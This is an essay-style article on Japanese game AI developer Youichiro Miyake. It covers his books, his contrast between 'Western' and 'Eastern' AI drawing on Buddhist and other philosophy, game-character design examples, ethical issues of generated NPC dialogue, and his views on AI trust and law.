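| FINAL FANTASY XVの人工知能 | The Artificial Intelligence of Final Fantasy XV | Born Digital | 2017 or later | The AI of one large game (co-written) |
| 人工知能のための哲学塾 | Philosophy Tutorial for Artificial Intelligence | BNN | 2016 | Philosophy for people who build AI |
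| 人工知能のための哲学塾 東洋哲学篇 | Philosophy Tutorial for Artificial Intelligence: Eastern Philosophy Edition | BNN | 2017 or later | The same project, using Eastern traditions |

Three of the English titles come from Miyake's Speaker Deck profile. The 2016 dates come from a speaker's introduction in Synced's *Awareness and Consciousness of Game Character in Digital Game World*, a report on a February 2017 seminar. That introduction lists three books but not the Final Fantasy XV volume or the Eastern one, so those two probably came later. *ゲームAI技術入門* appears to date from 2019, based on a library shelf mark. In it, Miyake starts with characters that seem conscious and points out that a few if-then rules are enough for the simple ones.

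Miyake has continued to write both kinds of book since 2020. Miyake's slides for the ministry study group list a technical book of about 300 pages from October 2021, which traces the AI of strategy games to its origins. They also list a collection of essays, most of them from philosophy and criticism magazines, that Seidosha published in July 2024. Square Enix's AI staff wrote a general introduction to game AI, with Miyake as chief author. Anyone can follow the first half of each chapter, and the second half is for specialists.

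### Awareness in game characters

Miyake's technical and philosophical books both deal with the practical problem that a character in a three-dimensional game must keep track of its surroundings and itself. On 16 February 2017, he presented this problem as a starting point for artificial awareness at the "consciousness club", a Tokyo seminar organised by Ryota Kanai, head of the company Araya Brain Imaging.

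According to Synced, Miyake defined intelligence in a game as the loop of sensing and acting through a body. In the abstract, he wrote that a character must also perceive its own body and mind. He said information changes as it passes through recognition, decision and movement, and compared this process to chemistry. He also called games a good field for testing models of consciousness.

Games suit such tests because developers can inspect every part of a character and rerun the same scene. But the tests can only show whether the character uses information about itself. The body layer in Final Fantasy XV already monitors a monster this way, and it would work just as well if the monster felt nothing. Miyake described awareness as something he still wanted to develop and did not attribute it to the game's characters.

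Joni Chung, who wrote the report, was surprised that such a sophisticated game ran on simple, elegant rules with little learning. Chung asked whether game AI needed machine learning, or a general system that would save developers from designing each level of the AI separately.

### "Western AI" and "Eastern AI"

In the philosophy books, Miyake makes a broader complaint about how engineers approach intelligence, for which he coined the terms "Western AI" and "Eastern AI". The critic Naoya Fujita took up the terms in a December 2023 interview for the official site of the science-fiction series Ghost in the Shell. The introduction to the interview, Kodansha's *The Potential of Eastern AI* (2023), summarises them. Western AI starts from a function, breaks it into parts and works downwards through words and logic. Eastern AI starts from a body and its relations with other things and works upwards,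 and it has to exist before it has a function.

Miyake said in the interview that he "would rather prioritize establishing a foundation as an existence", a remark that Killscreen's *Yuko Hasegawa pairs Yuk Hui with a game AI architect* (2026) later quoted. He accepted that the result might serve no purpose at first.

A developer who starts from function lists the game guard's jobs, such as patrolling and chasing, and builds each one. A developer who starts from existence would first build a creature that gets cold, tires and dislikes the dark, then find out whether it makes a good guard. This creature might abandon its post on a winter night. That would be a fault in a security robot, but it could make a memorable scene in a game.

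Miyake attributes the contrast to religion and language. According to Kodansha's summary, Western philosophy, influenced by monotheism, treats words and concepts as close to God, while Eastern philosophy treats them as illusory and passing. Miyake thinks this affects how readily a society accepts AI and how it develops the technology. His slides *Mindfulness and AI* (2019), posted under the account name miyayou, include a picture of the "Eastern view of intelligence" that shows a human, a deer, a single-celled paramecium, an AI and a Tamagotchi toy on one level, with a god in each.

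### Giving an AI attachments

Miyake made these slides for a book launch in February 2019. They present the argument across both halves of the philosophy project, beginning with the usual loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Miyake objects that this design treats the world and the mind as separate.

Some of the ideas Miyake uses to join them are Western. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each animal lives in its own world, made up of the signals its organs can detect and the actions its body can perform. Miyake also uses *différance*, the philosopher Jacques Derrida's term for how meaning always depends on differences and is always delayed. In Miyake's version, a mind expresses its present state, which opens a gap between the mind and what it has expressed. The mind absorbs the difference, but by then a new gap has opened. Miyake concludes that intelligence is a system that repeats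 this cycle.

The Eastern half deals with a question these tools leave open, which is where a character's wants and its sense of self come from. Here Miyake relies most on Consciousness-only Buddhism, a school that explains the whole world as a product of consciousness. Following the scholar Koitsu Yokoyama, he lists eight kinds:

- five senses, which grasp their objects without words
- a thinking mind, which sharpens the senses and puts their objects into concepts
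- a self-attached mind, which always looks at the deepest layer and clings to it as "I"
- the storehouse (*ālaya*), the deepest layer, which holds the "seeds" from which everything else grows, including the body.

People see and want things because of what rises from the storehouse. Buddhists call the resulting cravings and attachments *bonnō* (煩悩) and try to escape them, partly through a kind of wisdom that burns away the tainted seeds. Miyake, by contrast, wants engineers to find a way to give AI attachments, which programs lack. On one slide he asks whether developers could implement the process by which perception rises from the storehouse. He links this process to intentionality, the idea in European phenomenology that consciousness is always directed at something.

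Miyake then adds two movements from Ibn Arabi, a medieval Islamic thinker whom he reads through the Japanese philosopher Toshihiko Izutsu. In the ascending movement, a person draws back from the many things of the world towards a single source, and in the descending movement, something from that source appears in the world. Miyake draws both onto the diagram of a game character. One force pulls the character back to its own centre, which he identifies with mindfulness, and the other pushes it out into action.

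The last step comes from Huayan, a Buddhist school which teaches that nothing arises alone and that the whole universe takes part in each thing. On this view, a character comes into being together with its surroundings, rather than existing first and then thinking about them.

### Does the philosophy change the software?

The argument can clearly change what a developer tries to build. Whether it requires a new kind of software is harder to show, and attachment makes a good test. Suppose a guard is fond of a lantern. A developer could use the method of Chromehounds, which gave every goal a number, and add a term:

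score = usefulness + attachment

In an invented example, investigating a noise has a usefulness of 60 and no attachment, for a score of 60, while staying by the lantern has a usefulness of 10 and an attachment of 70, for a score of 80. The guard stays, and a player may well find this touching. But the developer chose the lantern and its attachment value, so this is still "Western AI" with an unusual entry in the table.

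To come closer to Miyake's storehouse, the guard would have to acquire its attachment to the light. The attachment could start at zero and gain a point each time the guard warmed itself there. Another guard, with a different history, might become attached to a dog. This changes the construction, since the designer no longer writes the list of wants. But it is an ordinary learning method, close to the reinforcement learning that Kuwahara used for the dragon, and a programmer could arrive at it without reading any Buddhist philosophy. *Youichiro Miyake*, a list of his academic papers, already includes one from 2016 on emotional AI for fighting games.

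One idea in the 2019 slides would be easy to implement. When the brain orders a movement, it also predicts how the body will feel afterwards, and a person notices a mismatch, such as when a step isn't where they expected it. Software could compare the predicted and actual positions of a character's foot and interrupt the character's plan if the gap was large. But Miyake's diagram of this idea concerns the body and the brain and does not depend on any Eastern doctrine. Other ideas, such as the participation of the whole universe in each object, are not specific enough for a programmer to implement.

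Final Fantasy XV is only weak evidence that the philosophy has changed how Miyake builds AI. Its designers drew the characters' states and behaviours by hand, from the top down, which matches his description of Western AI. The body layer and the tables that direct townspeople fit his description of Eastern AI better, because they give bodies and places an active part. But the loop of sensing and acting came to games from robotics and the MIT Media Lab.

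That history also weakens the contrast between East and West, as do Miyake's own sources. Uexküll, a European, made the relation between body and world central to biology. Miyake places Ibn Arabi on the Eastern side, but Ibn Arabi was a monotheist, so monotheism can't be what separates the two traditions. The Eastern material is not uniform either. On one slide Miyake says that Eastern philosophy has no centre, but in several diagrams he puts a single source of everything at the centre of the mind. He treats Ibn Arabi's absolute One, the *dao* of Laozi and Buddhist emptiness as names for the same point. A developer would need different designs for a character with a central source and a character without one.

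The books are more convincing as a way of finding neglected questions. An engineer who only asks what a character should do may never ask what it would care about, and Miyake uses *bonnō* to put that question first. To show that the books offer more than this, someone would have to build two versions of a character, one from a list of functions and one from a body with needs, and compare how players respond.

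A public talk on the same dispute between Miyake and the philosopher Yuk Hui was announced for 5 November 2026 at the International House of Japan in Tokyo. According to GameBusiness.jp, its question was whether Eastern intelligence can dwell in AI. Hui, a professor at Erasmus University Rotterdam, argues that there is no single universal technology, and uses the word "cosmotechnics" for the ways different cultures tie their technology to their worldview. The organisers proposed understanding AI as the product of many interacting intelligences.

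Killscreen compared this proposal to the three kinds of AI in Final Fantasy XV, where, it said, no single mind runs the world. The comparison is suggestive, but splitting the work among several AIs is not distinctively Eastern, since Miyake's main example of meta-AI is Left 4 Dead, an American game. Meta-AI can also overrule the characters, so the AIs in the game are less independent than the comparison implies.

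### Automatically written dialogue

In 2022, Miyake and Yusuke Mori presented a paper called "Ethical Issues in Automatic Dialogue Generation for Non-Player Characters in Digital Games" at a conference on big data. *GPT for Games* (2024), a review of research on language models in games, cites it.

Automatic dialogue removes a safeguard, the team's chance to hear each line before players do. Actors recorded every line in Final Fantasy XV in advance, but if a language model writes a companion's reply during play, the player may be the first person to read it.

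The same year, another research group warned in *Ontologically Faithful Generation of Non-Player Character Dialogues* (2022) that bias in the training data of two language models, T5 and GPT-3, could lead to offensive or discriminatory dialogue. The researchers intended their tool to suggest lines to writers, and hoped that professional developers would remove harmful ones before release. A game that generates speech as it runs would need an automatic filter, or limits on what a character can talk about, because nobody could review the lines first.

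By May 2026, Miyake was proposing a moderate use of generated material. Under the plan in the ministry slides, people would still make a complete game, and AI would add about 20% to suit the player, such as an extra dungeon floor, a new story branch or a small change to the music. Miyake expects much of this to be dull and perhaps one version in a thousand to be a masterpiece, so players would upload their versions to a server and rank them. Ranking is a sensible way to find good dungeons, but it does less to prevent harmful dialogue, because somebody has to see a line before anyone can vote it down.

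### Trust, law and the limits of AI

Miyake's clearest statements on the risks of AI concern trust. They appear in his 2023 account of *Can We Trust AI?*, by Osawa, Kawazoe and colleagues, which Bungeishunju published in September 2022. The book contains interviews with Miyake, the sociologist Masachi Osawa and the linguist Ai Kawazoe, followed by a round-table discussion.

Miyake's first concern is whether a society that enforced its laws through AI could step in before people break them. Courts usually judge an act after someone has committed it, which leaves people free to act first. A locked gate already prevents some acts, but software could prevent many more kinds. If it stopped someone by mistake, that person would have done nothing that a court could examine.

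The second concern is fairness, which Miyake argues nobody can guarantee in an AI as long as its creator's intentions shape it. He is right that it can't be guaranteed, but the same is true of any institution that people design, and outsiders can still test a system for particular kinds of unfair treatment. The third concern is that users may not know what they are trusting. For example, an assistant that seems to run on someone's phone may run on a company's server.

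These concerns apply to Miyake's own smart-city proposal. A meta-AI that directed crowds after an earthquake would act before anyone broke a rule, and its designers would decide whose route mattered most. In the 2023 account, Miyake asks how society can make AI fair but does not propose a particular law or regulator.

Miyake also uses "singularity" to mean a change in the relationship between people and AI, whereas most writers use it for the point at which machines outgrow human control or understanding. He uses it this way in both the 2023 account and the 2026 slides. There he expects two lines of development, people whose abilities AI extends and autonomous AI, to meet in a new kind of relationship. He predicts rapid progress in autonomous AI in the 2030s.

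The slides are less reliable on what AI can do now. Miyake writes that most AI cannot leave the "frame", or problem setting, that people give it. He says it cannot solve even a similar problem, and he lists driving among the open-ended tasks it basically cannot handle. This describes a chess program well, but current language models work on many problems that nobody trained them for individually, and driverless taxis already carry passengers on city streets. The narrower claim that people still choose most of the goals of AI systems is easier to defend.

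Miyake also returns to existence before function through the idea of frames. He argues that an AI that only fills a small frame inside a person's plan is an extension of that person and isn't cooperating with them, because cooperation requires a separate partner. Such independence is a reasonable aim for a game companion, which is more interesting with wishes of its own, but it would make Miyake's questions about trust more urgent in a system that runs a city's services.
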